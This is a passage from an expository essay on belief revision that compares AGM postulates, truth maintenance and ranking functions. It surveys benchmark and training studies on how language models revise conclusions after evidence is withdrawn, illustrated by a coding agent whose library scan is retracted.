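With the right order, contraction gives the same answers as truth maintenance. But the order has to reflect what supports each conclusion, and AGM takes the order as given. Almeida and Casals list this among the main obstacles to using AGM in practice, since the theory offers little guidance on how to obtain the order from users, data or experts. Gärdenfors suggested keeping beliefs with more explanatory power, such as natural laws, over single facts. That would favour the company's policy over one approval, but it wouldn't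 identify the release page as support for the claim about maintenance.

The postulates also don't guarantee minimal change. They allow an agent to discard its entire belief set when a new sentence contradicts it, keeping only that sentence and its consequences. Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, calls such a revision "amnesic". An agent that revised this way after reading one security advisory that contradicted its beliefs would forget the policy, the test results and its task.

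Rott also proved that comparing belief sets cannot identify a smallest revision. If two different consistent belief sets both accept a sentence the agent used to reject, each differs from the old set in a way the other does not, so neither is closer to it. The selection function or entrenchment order therefore determines how much the agent gives up.

### The recovery postulate

Recovery is the contraction postulate meant to prevent needless loss, and it is the most disputed. It looks obviously right in some cases. A person who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, and then finds that she does, seems to regain her original beliefs. Recovery also works for the Friday date, because it requires the agent to keep "if *s* then *f*" when it gives up *s*. If a scan of the right library then passes, the agent regains the date, much as a truth maintenance system restores a conclusion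 whose justification becomes valid again.

Recovery is a problem because it makes the agent keep "if *x* then *y*" for every *y* it believed, even when it never had a reason to connect the two. In the standard counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then reveals that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that she had a child. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Under recovery, the reader still believes "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" and the same sentence about a daughter, so after the report the reader again believes both details from the novel.

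An agent could make the same mistake with the scan. Suppose the report on the wrong library read "passed with no warnings". When the agent stops believing that its own library passed, it also has to drop "passed with no warnings", but recovery makes it keep "if the library passed, it passed with no warnings". If a scan of the right library then returns only "passed", the agent concludes that there were no warnings, based on the report about the wrong library.

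Defenders of minimal change have looked for a weaker condition than recovery. Core-retainment allows the agent to drop a belief only if it contributes in some way to implying *x*, but for closed belief sets this entails recovery. Severe withdrawal, which Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied in detail, avoids recovery by keeping *y* only if *y* is more entrenched than *x*. But for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them also removes the other. A scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* could give up at most one of these beliefs while keeping the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet found a plausible contraction for closed belief sets that avoids recovery.

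Another reply is that recovery rarely matters, since its effects vanish, as Rott notes, when contraction is only a step towards revision. To learn *x*, the agent first gives up not-*x* but keeps conditionals that begin "if not-*x*". Once it adds *x*, those conditionals are true but useless. This reply doesn't help with a retraction notice, where the agent gives up a belief without then adding its negation.

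### Foundations against coherence

The two classical accounts reflect an older philosophical disagreement. Truth maintenance is based on the foundations view that every belief needs a reason. On the coherence view, an agent may keep any belief that fits with its other beliefs, however it acquired that belief. Gilbert Harman defended the coherence view in *Change in View* (1986), as did Gärdenfors in a 1990 article, and Doyle replied to both.

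They first point to experiments in which people seldom remember why they believe something, and often go on believing it after the evidence has been completely discredited. Harman thought this broadly reasonable, because a belief that has caused no trouble doesn't need to be justified again. Gärdenfors added that agents rarely have to withdraw a justification, so keeping track of every source is "intellectually extremely costly" for little benefit. This is a serious point for a language model agent, which may never learn that any of its tool results was wrong. Gärdenfors also argued that an entrenchment order already contains much of the information that reasons provide. By Wolfgang Spohn's definition, one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first means losing the second.

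Doyle replied that a useful program need not share human habits. Truth maintenance can implement Harman's conservatism by giving each belief a default justification that holds unless someone challenges that belief directly. In the library example, such an agent would ship on Friday because the user challenged the scan, not the date. This kind of conservatism therefore results in under-withdrawal whenever a notice mentions only the premise.

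Doyle pointed out that Gärdenfors had not compared figures for computation time. When no justification has an OUT-list, updating the labels takes, at worst, time proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved. With OUT-lists, it can take exponential time, as can revision from a fixed entrenchment order. If the order is to carry the same information as reasons, the agent must also update it whenever it draws a new inference. Almeida and Casals describe AGM revision as generally co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

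Doyle's strongest objection is that, on Spohn's definition, something counts as a reason for a claim only if it is the sole reason. The claim that the library is actively maintained still holds without the scan or without the release page, so neither counts as a reason for it.

Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, go further and argue that a workable theory must consider the arguments behind an agent's beliefs, as well as the beliefs themselves and the logical relations between them. Other work suggests that the gap is narrower. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proves that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. Baltag, Renne and Smets (2015), in *Revisable Justified Belief*, add explicit reasons to a logic closely related to AGM and show that the logic's theorems carry over exactly.

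If the two theories can represent the same changes, the choice between them depends on which information an agent can supply. At turn 9, the library agent can note that it used the scan result and the policy. Ranking "approved even if the scan failed" against every other sentence it believes would be much harder. Doyle also argues on practical grounds that recording a new inference as a reason is simpler than reworking a ranking of beliefs, because the inference is already a reason.

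### Belief bases and kernels

Within the AGM tradition, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed an approach much closer to truth maintenance. It replaces the closed belief set with a belief base, a set A of sentences that the agent holds independently of its other beliefs. The agent still believes everything in Cn(A), but sentences outside A are "merely derived", and the agent drops them as soon as the base no longer implies them.

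Two agents can therefore believe the same things and still react differently to new information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob infers the second from the first and his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

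Kernel contraction works directly on the base. An *x*-kernel is a subset of the base that implies *x* but would not if it lost any sentence. To remove *x*, kernel contraction uses an incision function to choose at least one sentence from every *x*-kernel, then deletes the chosen sentences so that the remaining base no longer implies *x*.

These kernels correspond closely to the minimal assumption sets in de Kleer's truth maintenance system. As before, let *s*, *r*, *p* and *t* stand for relying on the scan, the release page, the policy and the tests. If the rules connecting them to the agent's conclusions are part of the logic, the kernels for "actively maintained" are {*s*} and {*r*}, and the only kernel for the Friday date is {*s*, *p*, *t*}. De Kleer's labels for those conclusions contain the same sets. A minimal nogood is a kernel for a contradiction, and an incision function chooses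 a culprit from it. A belief base may also contain the rules, in which case the agent can give up a rule instead of a fact, whereas de Kleer's system treats the recorded justifications as fixed.

To contract this base by *s*, the agent deletes only *s*, because the only *s*-kernel is {*s*}. It needs no entrenchment order to make this choice. The approval and the Friday date lose their support, while the claim about maintenance still follows from *r*. Recovery also fails, as it should. If the base contains "passed with no warnings" and the agent has to give up "passed", it deletes the longer sentence, and adding "passed" later does not restore it. A postulate called relevance replaces recovery and limits losses by allowing the agent to delete a sentence only if it would help to imply *x*.

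All of this depends on what goes into the base. Suppose the agent saved "the service may use the library" as a memory note, and the base holds it as an independent belief. A truth maintenance system with no recorded link between the note and the scan would leave the note in place. Kernel contraction can remove it. The policy permits a library only after a passing scan, so the note and the policy together imply that the library passed, and {note, policy} is a second *s*-kernel. The agent has to delete one of them. It should delete the note, but the definition of an incision function also allows it to delete the company's policy instead.

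### When the new information is false

In both contraction and revision, the success postulate gives the new input priority over everything the agent already believes, apart from logical truths. The agent therefore withdraws a sound approval if somebody mistakenly tells it that the scan covered another library, or if it receives a forged retraction notice.

Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, list this priority among the theory's background assumptions. The agent must have some good reason to trust the input more than its old beliefs, and they add that this assumption "is obviously not the right one in every situation". Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, distinguish receiving information from accepting it. In their example, a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster drops a heavy book and a light one from the tower of Pisa and sees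 them land together. One trial will probably not change her mind. On this view, the AGM postulates apply only after the agent has decided to accept the information.

Credibility-limited revision makes that decision part of the theory. It specifies a set C of credible sentences. If *x* is in C, the agent revises by *x* in the usual way, and otherwise K stays unchanged. In Makinson's screened revision, the agent instead protects a core of beliefs and rejects any input that conflicts with it. In selective revision, the agent may accept part of a message, such as the claim that the company owns two libraries with similar names, but not the claim that the scan covered the wrong one. The closest match for a retraction notice is shielded contraction, in which the agent removes *x* only if *x* belongs to a set of retractable sentences.

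These methods depend on what a message asserts, but an agent usually has to consider who sent it. The sentence "the scan covered a different library" deserves more weight when it comes from the user than from a comment on a web page, but it is either in C or not, regardless of who sent it. An agent would need a separate set for each source, or sentences that name their source.

The message may also be evidence of more than what it states. Friedman and Halpern point out in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* that AGM revision assumes that an observation carries no information except that its content should be believed. A trekker in Nepal who sees on television that it is raining in Boston also learns that cable television has reached Nepal. Similarly, an agent that finds a retraction notice about its own scan on a public web page learns that someone outside the company knows about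 the scan.

### Undoing an old input

The postulates describe a single change to a given belief set, but at turn 40 the agent has to undo something it learned at turn 4, after accepting many other things in between. Friedman and Halpern show why the theory doesn't handle this well. Suppose an agent believes *x* and *y* and learns that they are not both true. It keeps whichever it believed more strongly, but the belief set doesn't record which that was. An entrenchment order can supply this information for one revision, but that revision produces a new belief set without a new order, so the agent has nothing to guide the next change.

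Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four postulates for successive revisions, in which the agent learns *x* and then *y*:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If *y* implies *x*, then (K \* *x*) \* *y* = K \* *y* | More specific information makes the earlier information redundant |
| DP2 | If *y* implies ¬*x*, then (K \* *x*) \* *y* = K \* *y* | Contrary information cancels the earlier information |
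| DP3 | If *x* ∈ K \* *y*, then *x* ∈ (K \* *x*) \* *y* | If the agent would believe *x* after learning *y* alone, learning *x* first does not change that |
| DP4 | If ¬*x* ∉ K \* *y*, then ¬*x* ∉ (K \* *x*) \* *y* | If learning *y* alone would not make the agent reject *x*, learning *x* first does not change that |

DP2 cancels only the input immediately before the new one, so it doesn't cover the library agent, which read the release page after the scan report. If the agent learns that its library did not pass the scan, DP3 and DP4 don't guarantee that it will still believe what the page showed. DP4 guarantees only that it won't start to disbelieve the page, provided the news about the scan alone would not have made it do so.

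Craig Boutilier proposed a method that satisfies all four postulates and does forget the page. When a new observation contradicts the agent's beliefs, the agent goes back to the last point without a conflict and ignores everything it observed between then and the new observation. This can give odd results, as in an example from Darwiche and Pearl. An observer sees a strange animal, takes it for a bird, and then notices that it is red. When an expert explains that it is a mammal, the observer stops believing that it is red. In the library example, the method would discard the release page and the test results along with the scan, much like a rollback to before turn 4.

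More fundamentally, Freund and Lehmann found that DP2 contradicts the AGM postulates if revision acts on belief sets alone. Revising any belief set K by a contradiction produces the set of all sentences. Suppose the agent then learns a logical truth. Since this implies that the contradiction is false, DP2 requires the same result as learning the logical truth from K directly, which is K itself. But the agent can't recover K from the set of all sentences, because that set contains no information about what the agent believed before. Friedman and Halpern explain that the conflict disappears if revision acts on a richer state, such as a ranking of possible situations, and the agent never has to accept a contradiction.

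Spohn's ranking functions are one such state. Each possible situation *w* gets a number κ(*w*), where 0 means unsurprising and higher numbers mean more surprising. The rank κ(*x*) of a sentence is the lowest rank of any situation in which it is true, and an agent believes whatever is true in every situation ranked 0. To believe *x* with firmness *n*, the agent re-ranks each situation as follows:

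- if *x* is true in *w*, the new rank is κ(*w*) − κ(*x*);
- if *x* is false in *w*, the new rank is κ(*w*) − κ(¬*x*) + *n*.

Setting *n* to 0 leaves the agent with no opinion about *x*, which is what a retraction notice asks for. Suppose the library agent starts with no opinions, accepts the scan result with firmness 2 at turn 4, and accepts the release page with firmness 1 at turn 6. At turn 40, it resets the scan result to 0:

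| Situation | Start | Turn 4 | Turn 6 | Turn 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library passed, page accurate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Library passed, page inaccurate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Library did not pass, page accurate | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Library did not pass, page inaccurate | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The agent ends with no opinion about the scan and still believes the page. It has removed an old premise without losing what it learned afterwards. This works because the ranking treats the two sources as unrelated and the agent has a number for every combination of facts. The combinations grow exponentially with the number of facts, as de Kleer's labels can.

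Friedman and Halpern also object that nobody has given a good general answer to how firmly an agent should hold a new belief. Darwiche and Pearl's own method assigns a firmness of 1 to any belief the agent did not already hold, which Friedman and Halpern find ad hoc. More broadly, they complain that researchers keep proposing postulates without first settling what an agent's state contains and whether its observations are certain or merely believed.

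They develop one answer in detail, in which the agent's state includes the sequence of its observations and every observation counts as knowledge. Such an agent can never observe *x* and later observe not-*x*, so when a sensor is unreliable, they suggest treating the reading as the observation and keeping it separate from the fact it is supposed to measure. The library agent would then record at turn 4 that the scanner returned a pass, and at turn 40 that the user said the scan covered a different library. Both records stay true, and the agent uses them together to decide what to believe about the library, which may mean retracting an earlier belief.

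## The view that the model can revise its own conclusions

Both classical accounts require someone else to make the hardest judgements, such as which statements mean the same thing and how well each one is supported. A language model can often make these judgements by reading the history, so the simplest proposal is to give it the retraction notice and let it reconsider its own conclusions.

There is a good case for this view. At turn 40 the scan report, the release page, the company's policy and the user's message are all in the context window, and nobody had to guess in advance which premise would fail. The model can also handle reasons that fit badly into a justification. Suppose the user had written that the scan covered last week's version of the same library. Whether the approval still holds would depend on what changed in that week, which the model can look up and weigh, while a node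 can only be IN or OUT. Developers can also train models to revise better, and several experiments have produced large gains this way.

### What a retraction notice cannot delete

The difficulty comes from how language models read. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which compute a key and a value (both lists of numbers) for every token at each layer and store them. To produce the next token, the model computes a query *q* at its current position and compares it with every stored key. If the keys are k₁, …, kₙ, the values are v₁, …, vₙ and each key has *d* numbers, this step, known as attention, yields

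a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = exp(*q*·kᵢ/√*d*) / (exp(*q*·k₁/√*d*) + … + exp(*q*·kₙ/√*d*)).

The weights aᵢ are all greater than zero and add up to 1, so every earlier token contributes something. *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes attention as having "no mechanism for selective inhibition". A retraction notice adds its own keys and values but leaves the old ones unchanged. Since the model cannot delete the scan report, it has to discount it.

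A model could give almost no weight to a report containing a retracted premise, because an attention weight can be very close to zero. But it has to read the report to find out which premise the retraction notice refers to, and then not use that premise as support.

The premise has also affected later parts of the context. Park and colleagues distinguish the stored keys and values of the original evidence from those of the earlier question and answer. The model computed the question and answer's keys and values after reading the evidence, so they may carry information derived from it. Even if the library agent gave turn 4 no weight, the approval it wrote at turn 9 could still indicate that the library had passed.

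Old text in a model's context competes with new text. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates in which each new value for an item replaced the last, then asked for the final values. Although the final values appeared just before the question, accuracy fell towards zero as the number of replaced values grew, and the models' wrong answers were values that later updates had overwritten. Telling the models to ignore the earlier input helped little. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) covers 39 models, and in all of them earlier information disrupted recall of later information more than the reverse. Both tests use many replacements, so they probably overstate the influence of a single withdrawn report.

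A correction can also leave the model's internal state partly unchanged. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examines a conversation about chakras in which a model's internal representation of what is factual shifted. When a user asked the model at the end to review its replies, it criticised them as misleading. This reversed the shift only partly, even though the model's words amounted to a full retraction.

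### A candidate loses its priority

Park and colleagues measured how models respond to withdrawn evidence. A model answers a question from a body of evidence. Its own answer stays in the conversation, and the next message withdraws part of the evidence and repeats the question. The withdrawal changes the right answer in some cases but not in others, so a model can't do well by always repeating its answer or always changing it.

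The researchers wrote one dataset, SimplePriority, themselves. It lists three candidates with different scores and gives one of them priority. The rule is to choose the candidate with priority or, if there is none, the one with the highest score. The second message withdraws the priority. If the candidate that lost priority also has the highest score, the answer should stay the same.

The other three datasets adapt existing benchmarks. In bAbI, the model reads reports of people's movements and identifies where someone is. If the latest report about Mary is withdrawn, the model should answer with her previously reported location. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, the model judges whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. In one ProofWriter example, Anne is blue and kind, blue people are quiet, and kind people are quiet. If "Anne is blue" is withdrawn, it still follows that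 she is quiet, as long as she is still kind.

The ten models were three sizes each of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, plus Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B. All had open weights and between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent. "Reasoned" means the model wrote a brief explanation before its second answer.

| Dataset | First answer | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, reasoned | Should change, reasoned |
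|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

The SimplePriority result is the most informative because the task itself was easy for the models. They answered the first question perfectly, and after the withdrawal they only had to find the largest of three numbers. But when the answer should have stayed the same, they got it wrong more than half the time.

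The 93.1% for changed answers is much higher, but a mistaken method would also produce it. Suppose a model takes "withdraw B's priority" to mean that B is no longer a candidate, and picks the higher of the other two scores. This gives the right answer unless B has the top score, in which case the model wrongly picks the runner-up. Some models' explanations show them making this mistake. In one case, S lost its priority but still had the highest score, 837, and Gemma 3 12B and 27B chose X for having "the highest score at 774". An agent that made the same mistake at turn 40 would remove the library from the project because the library's scan no longer counted.

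FOLIO has a similar shortcut. Whenever the answer should change, it changes to "unknown", so a model that answered "unknown" after every withdrawal would score 100% on those cases and zero on the rest. The actual averages, 81.3% and 30.9%, are skewed the same way. On ProofWriter, the models without reasoning did little better than guessing among three answers. They had also struggled with the first question, so their scores are weaker evidence about withdrawal.

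In some explanations, models also treated unsupported statements as false. After one ProofWriter withdrawal, Qwen3-32B wrote that the statement could no longer be derived and then answered "false" instead of "unknown". The same mistake in the library example would be telling customers that the library had failed its scan.

Scores varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the SimplePriority cases where the answer should stay, Qwen3-32B scored 97.8% without reasoning and Llama 3.1 8B 91.1%, while both OLMo models scored below 1%. Brief reasoning raised Qwen3-14B from 17.1% to 97.5%, but Mistral 7B only from 5.4% to 9.0%. Some of these models can therefore do the simple task almost perfectly, but even the strongest did worse on FOLIO. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B kept the right answer in 62.6% of FOLIO cases and Gemma 3 27B in 74.0%.

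### Telling the model to look again

Park and colleagues tried to remedy this by telling five of the models what a withdrawal means, for example by instructing them to judge from the remaining evidence and keep the earlier answer if it was still supported. When the models answered without reasoning, such instructions raised accuracy on the cases where the answer should stay by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Generic advice to read carefully and be accurate, which didn't mention the remaining evidence, raised it by 1.4 points.

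The two kinds of instruction raised accuracy on SimplePriority by 8.6 and 7.0 points, so most of the benefit there may have come from encouraging the model to be careful in general. Both slightly lowered accuracy on FOLIO. No type of instruction raised average accuracy above 45.2% when the answer should stay the same, while accuracy remained above 70% when the answer should change.

The researchers also tested whether the earlier answer was reducing the models' accuracy by preventing the last token of the prompt from attending to it. On SimplePriority, this raised accuracy by only 0.9 points in cases where the answer should stay the same, whereas blocking the original evidence lowered it by 12.3 points. These results fit the explanation that models misinterpret the withdrawal better than the explanation that their earlier answer biases them. On bAbI, blocking both cut accuracy by almost 40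 points, while on FOLIO accuracy hardly changed. The test is weak because information can still reach the answer through other tokens, and because the comparison runs used separately generated first answers.

When asked, the models reported needing to return to the original evidence more often after a withdrawal than before. But on every dataset except SimplePriority, they reported less need when the answer should stay the same, and in those cases they often erred by overlooking support that remained. These reports do not show whether a model actually used the evidence.

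### Too much kept, too much dropped

Earlier work had found that models struggle to tell when to update their conclusions. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning*, introduced a dataset called Belief-R and tested about 30 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. For example, a model is first told that a student will study late if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. The conclusion that she will study late is no longer certain if the model is then told that she will do so provided the building stays open, but it still holds if the model is instead told that she will also study late when she has textbooks to read.

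Models that were good at updating conclusions when they should tended to be poor at keeping the ones that still held. The best average across the two kinds of cases was about 50%, which a model could have reached by never revising a conclusion. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference, and asking for a plan first added about one point.

Belief-R only adds premises. *ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, presented at a workshop in 2025) adds or removes facts and rules at every turn and asks the model to reassess its conclusion. Models often failed to stay logically consistent. But Park and colleagues point out that a removal always changes the answer in *ReviseQA*, so the benchmark can't show whether a model drops a conclusion that still has support.

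*AGM-Bench*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests seven models directly against the AGM postulates. Its 2,400 synthetic scenarios cover six postulates for a single revision and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates for successive revisions. All seven models usually accepted the new information (Success) and avoided contradictions (Consistency). They systematically violated Inclusion, which the benchmark treats as a test of minimal change, and Preservation, which requires unrelated beliefs to stay the same. Success and Consistency are also the least demanding postulates, since a model could satisfy both by keeping only the new sentence, which Rott calls amnesic revision.

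When the models had to revise their conclusions repeatedly, they kept information that an earlier message had retracted and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. An agent may therefore ship code with an unscanned library and also drop the correct conclusion that the tests passed.

A small experiment shows the same two errors separately. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) made one small edit to the premises of a logic problem and asked the question again. Qwen3-1.7B gave the right answer every time an edit added support for a statement, and never when an edit removed or defeated that support. Qwen3-0.6B avoided outdated answers only by answering "uncertain" to everything. Phi-4-mini did much better, with 85% of its revised answers correct, but sometimes changed its answer after an irrelevant edit. Each model saw only 20 or 30 problems and could not reason before answering.

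Qwen3-4B rarely gives up a ProofWriter answer that has lost its support. Dhanda found that it never did so, and Park and colleagues found that it answered correctly in 15.4% of such cases. On FOLIO, however, the same model correctly changed its answer in 91.0% of the cases that called for a change, but correctly kept it in only 35.6% of the cases that did not. Whether a model changes its answers too rarely or too often therefore depends on the task, so a developer cannot correct the error with a standing instruction to be more or less willing to reconsider.

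*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) is a benchmark that tests separately whether a model understands an update and whether it acts on it. It uses invented words, so that models can't rely on prior knowledge, and reveals facts one at a time. After each fact, the model must judge whether a conclusion follows and, in some tests, whether the fact strengthened or weakened it. Nearly all of the nine models handled facts that supported their current answer better than facts that defeated it. Several correctly identified a fact as weakening the conclusion but left the conclusion unchanged. Asking an agent whether it understood a correction is therefore an inadequate check, because a correct reply does not show that the agent's decisions have changed.

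### Training a model to revise

Training has produced much larger gains than instructions. Park and colleagues fine-tuned five of their models, from 4 to 14 billion parameters, on answers given after a withdrawal. They used only 500 examples for each adapted benchmark and 1,000 for SimplePriority. They tested each model on new cases from the same dataset, and the SimplePriority-trained version on the other three datasets as well. The table shows the average change in percentage points, without reasoning.

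| Test dataset | Trained on it: answer should stay | Trained on it: answer should change | Trained on SimplePriority: should stay | Trained on SimplePriority: should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | +44.5 | +9.2 | | |
| FOLIO | +36.1 | +2.3 | +6.0 | −3.6 |
| ProofWriter | +53.2 | +33.7 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| bAbI | +31.5 | +44.7 | +5.8 | +5.1 |

After training, every model scored about 99% or more on SimplePriority. The gains on the other datasets were far smaller and varied by model. On FOLIO cases where the answer should stay the same, Gemma 3 4B gained 23.4 points from SimplePriority training, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 10.8.

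One reason may be that SimplePriority doesn't require a model to learn about support. After every withdrawal in that dataset, the right answer is the candidate with the highest score. A model can learn this rule and answer every question correctly without learning anything that would help it decide whether Anne is still quiet. Training on all four datasets in turn improved results overall, though accuracy on the earlier ones sometimes fell unless the training also repeated their examples.

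Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, trained models on a task with less room for such shortcuts. In their benchmark, BeliefTrack, a model must list every hypothesis that fits the evidence so far. In Rule Discovery, the hypotheses are rules about triples of numbers, and each piece of evidence is a triple marked as obeying or breaking the hidden rule. In Circuit Diagnosis, the hypotheses are possible faults in a circuit, and the evidence is instrument readings.

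Suppose the possible rules are that the numbers ascend, that their sum exceeds 10, and that they span at most 5. If the model is told that (3, 8, 1) breaks the hidden rule, it should drop the sum rule, because these numbers add up to 12. The other two rules remain possible, since the triple breaks both. If the model is later told that this was wrong and the triple obeys the hidden rule, it has to restore the sum rule and drop the other two. A model that only removed rules would fail to restore the sum rule.

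The benchmark counts three kinds of failure. In a failed stay, the model gives the wrong set when new evidence should have changed nothing. In a failed update, it gives the wrong set after a correction. In a failed isolation, it answers correctly on clean evidence but incorrectly once the messages also contain irrelevant material, such as an appeal to authority.

Xu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score for an answer was the number of hypotheses it shared with the correct set, divided by the number that appeared in either. In the example, answering with the rule about the sum alone would score 1, and adding the rule about ascending numbers would reduce the score to 1/2. The researchers trained one version of each model on each environment and tested both versions on both, using rules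 and faults that had not appeared in training. These are the failure rates of Qwen3.5-9B, in per cent:

| Test | Untrained | With a detailed prompt | Trained on Rule Discovery | Trained on Circuit Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule Discovery: failed stay | 47.0 | 49.0 | 6.0 | 31.0 |
| Rule Discovery: failed update | 60.0 | 69.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| Rule Discovery: failed isolation | 83.7 | 81.4 | 18.6 | 41.9 |
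| Circuit Diagnosis: failed stay | 43.2 | 47.4 | 20.0 | 12.1 |
| Circuit Diagnosis: failed update | 62.7 | 63.5 | 21.4 | 15.9 |
| Circuit Diagnosis: failed isolation | 95.4 | 81.4 | 34.9 | 16.3 |

These rates are high partly because a case counts as a failure if the model gets it wrong in any of three attempts. If the attempts were independent and the cases equally hard, a 60% failure rate would correspond to about 26% for a single attempt.

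The detailed prompt told the model to keep a list of valid evidence, test every hypothesis against it and restore hypotheses when a correction required it. This prompt made failed updates slightly more common, even though it was a fair description of the right procedure. Training reduced every kind of failure in both environments. The failure rates fell by 70.9% when averaged over Qwen3.5-9B and the older Qwen2.5-7B. Failures involving irrelevant material also became less common, although the training examples contained no such material.

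Xu and colleagues reproduced part of the improvement without training the model's weights. They took cases that the untrained model got wrong and the trained one got right, and averaged the difference between the two models' internal states just before the answer. Adding this average to the untrained model's state on new cases reduced the three failure rates by 78.6%, 92.3% and 48.8% in Rule Discovery, and by between 12.8% and 23.5% in Circuit Diagnosis. The average reduction was 46.1%.

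The researchers also asked models to rank the hypotheses at each turn. The untrained model often kept hypotheses near the bottom of its ranking after a correction should have restored them. At other times it ranked a correct hypothesis first but left it out of its answer, much like the models that recognised that a conclusion had been weakened but kept it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, trained models on conversations closer to ordinary use. In one setting, a user poses a maths problem with some wrong figures and then corrects them one at a time. The researchers found that models often solve such a problem when they receive all the correct information in one message and fail when they receive it through corrections. They used GPT-4o to classify the errors and traced 70 to 90% of failures in multi-turn conversations to the models' own earlier replies.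 Final answers were about as similar to the previous reply when that reply had misled the model as when it had helped.

Their remedy trains the model using its own ability to answer when all the information comes in a single message. A response earns one reward for being correct and a smaller one for being likely under the original model when given only the merged, correct information. In effect, this teaches the model to answer as if the mistake had never been in the conversation. Accuracy on the correction task rose from 60.3 to 74.5% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 81.4 to 89.8% for Qwen3-4B. Training only on maths also raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on programming problems from 37.0 to 55.2%, though in those problems the user added information without correcting any.

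Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward only for correctness, achieved most of the gain on corrections, and slightly exceeded that gain for Qwen2.5-7B. Imitating correct answers did worse, and lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 60.3% to 53.3%. Reinforcement learning may transfer better because it rewards whatever reasoning leads to a right answer, while Park and colleagues trained their models only on the final answer. Another possible reason is that BeliefTrack's two environments are more alike than SimplePriority and FOLIO, since both require a list of the hypotheses that fit all the evidence.

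### Does the model reassess, or only react?

A critic of this view can accept that training works and still doubt that models reconsider their evidence. The critic would say that models have learned that a withdrawal usually calls for a different answer, and that training only replaces one habit with another. The choice of the runner-up in SimplePriority supports this reading, as does the finding that instructions to look at the remaining evidence barely outperformed advice to be careful. Park and colleagues leave open whether their fine-tuned models reassess anything or have learned patterns specific to each task.

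The best evidence that the model can revise its own conclusions is the transfer result in BeliefTrack. Training a model on number rules reduced its failed updates on circuits from 62.7% to 21.4%, even though the training contained no circuit patterns to memorise. The correct set also changes from case to case, so no fixed reaction to a correction would be right very often. The model therefore probably learned something general about testing hypotheses against the current evidence. However, every correction in BeliefTrack supplies the right value, so the result doesn't show that the model can give up a premise without a replacement. The library agent would have to do this, because it is told that it can't use the old scan result but isn't given a new one.

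Longer reasoning helps as well. In DERELAB, Qwen3-32B averaged 70.8% without reasoning and more than 78% with it. GPT-5.1, tested without reasoning, averaged 72.5% and ranked below GPT-5-mini, a smaller model that did reason. Writing out the remaining evidence gives a model a fresh, correct restatement to attend to, which may be why even a brief explanation helped Qwen3-14B so much.

Models' ability to revise their conclusions has limits. In *AGM-Bench*, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were better than ordinary chat models at a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped when an update arrived while a model was still reasoning, especially late in the process. This was partly because models began to doubt their earlier reasoning and ended up with wrong answers, though GPT-OSS, OpenAI's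 open-weight model, rarely did this.

Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Xu and colleagues tried three larger ones, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus, in a pilot test of 135 Rule Discovery cases with irrelevant material, and error rates ranged from 20.0 to 46.7%. That pilot tested whether models ignore distractions, and none of the three was tested on correction. Large models did better than small ones on SimplePriority, which suggests that current models would handle a single clear withdrawal well. But the reversal under repeated revision is a reason not to assume the same for a long task.

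The experiments also make revision easier by prompting the model to revisit its conclusions. Park and colleagues repeat the question immediately after the withdrawal, and BeliefTrack requires the full set of hypotheses at every turn. The library agent gets no such prompt, so it has to think of the Friday date and the email on its own before it can reconsider them.

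## The view that software must record what rests on what

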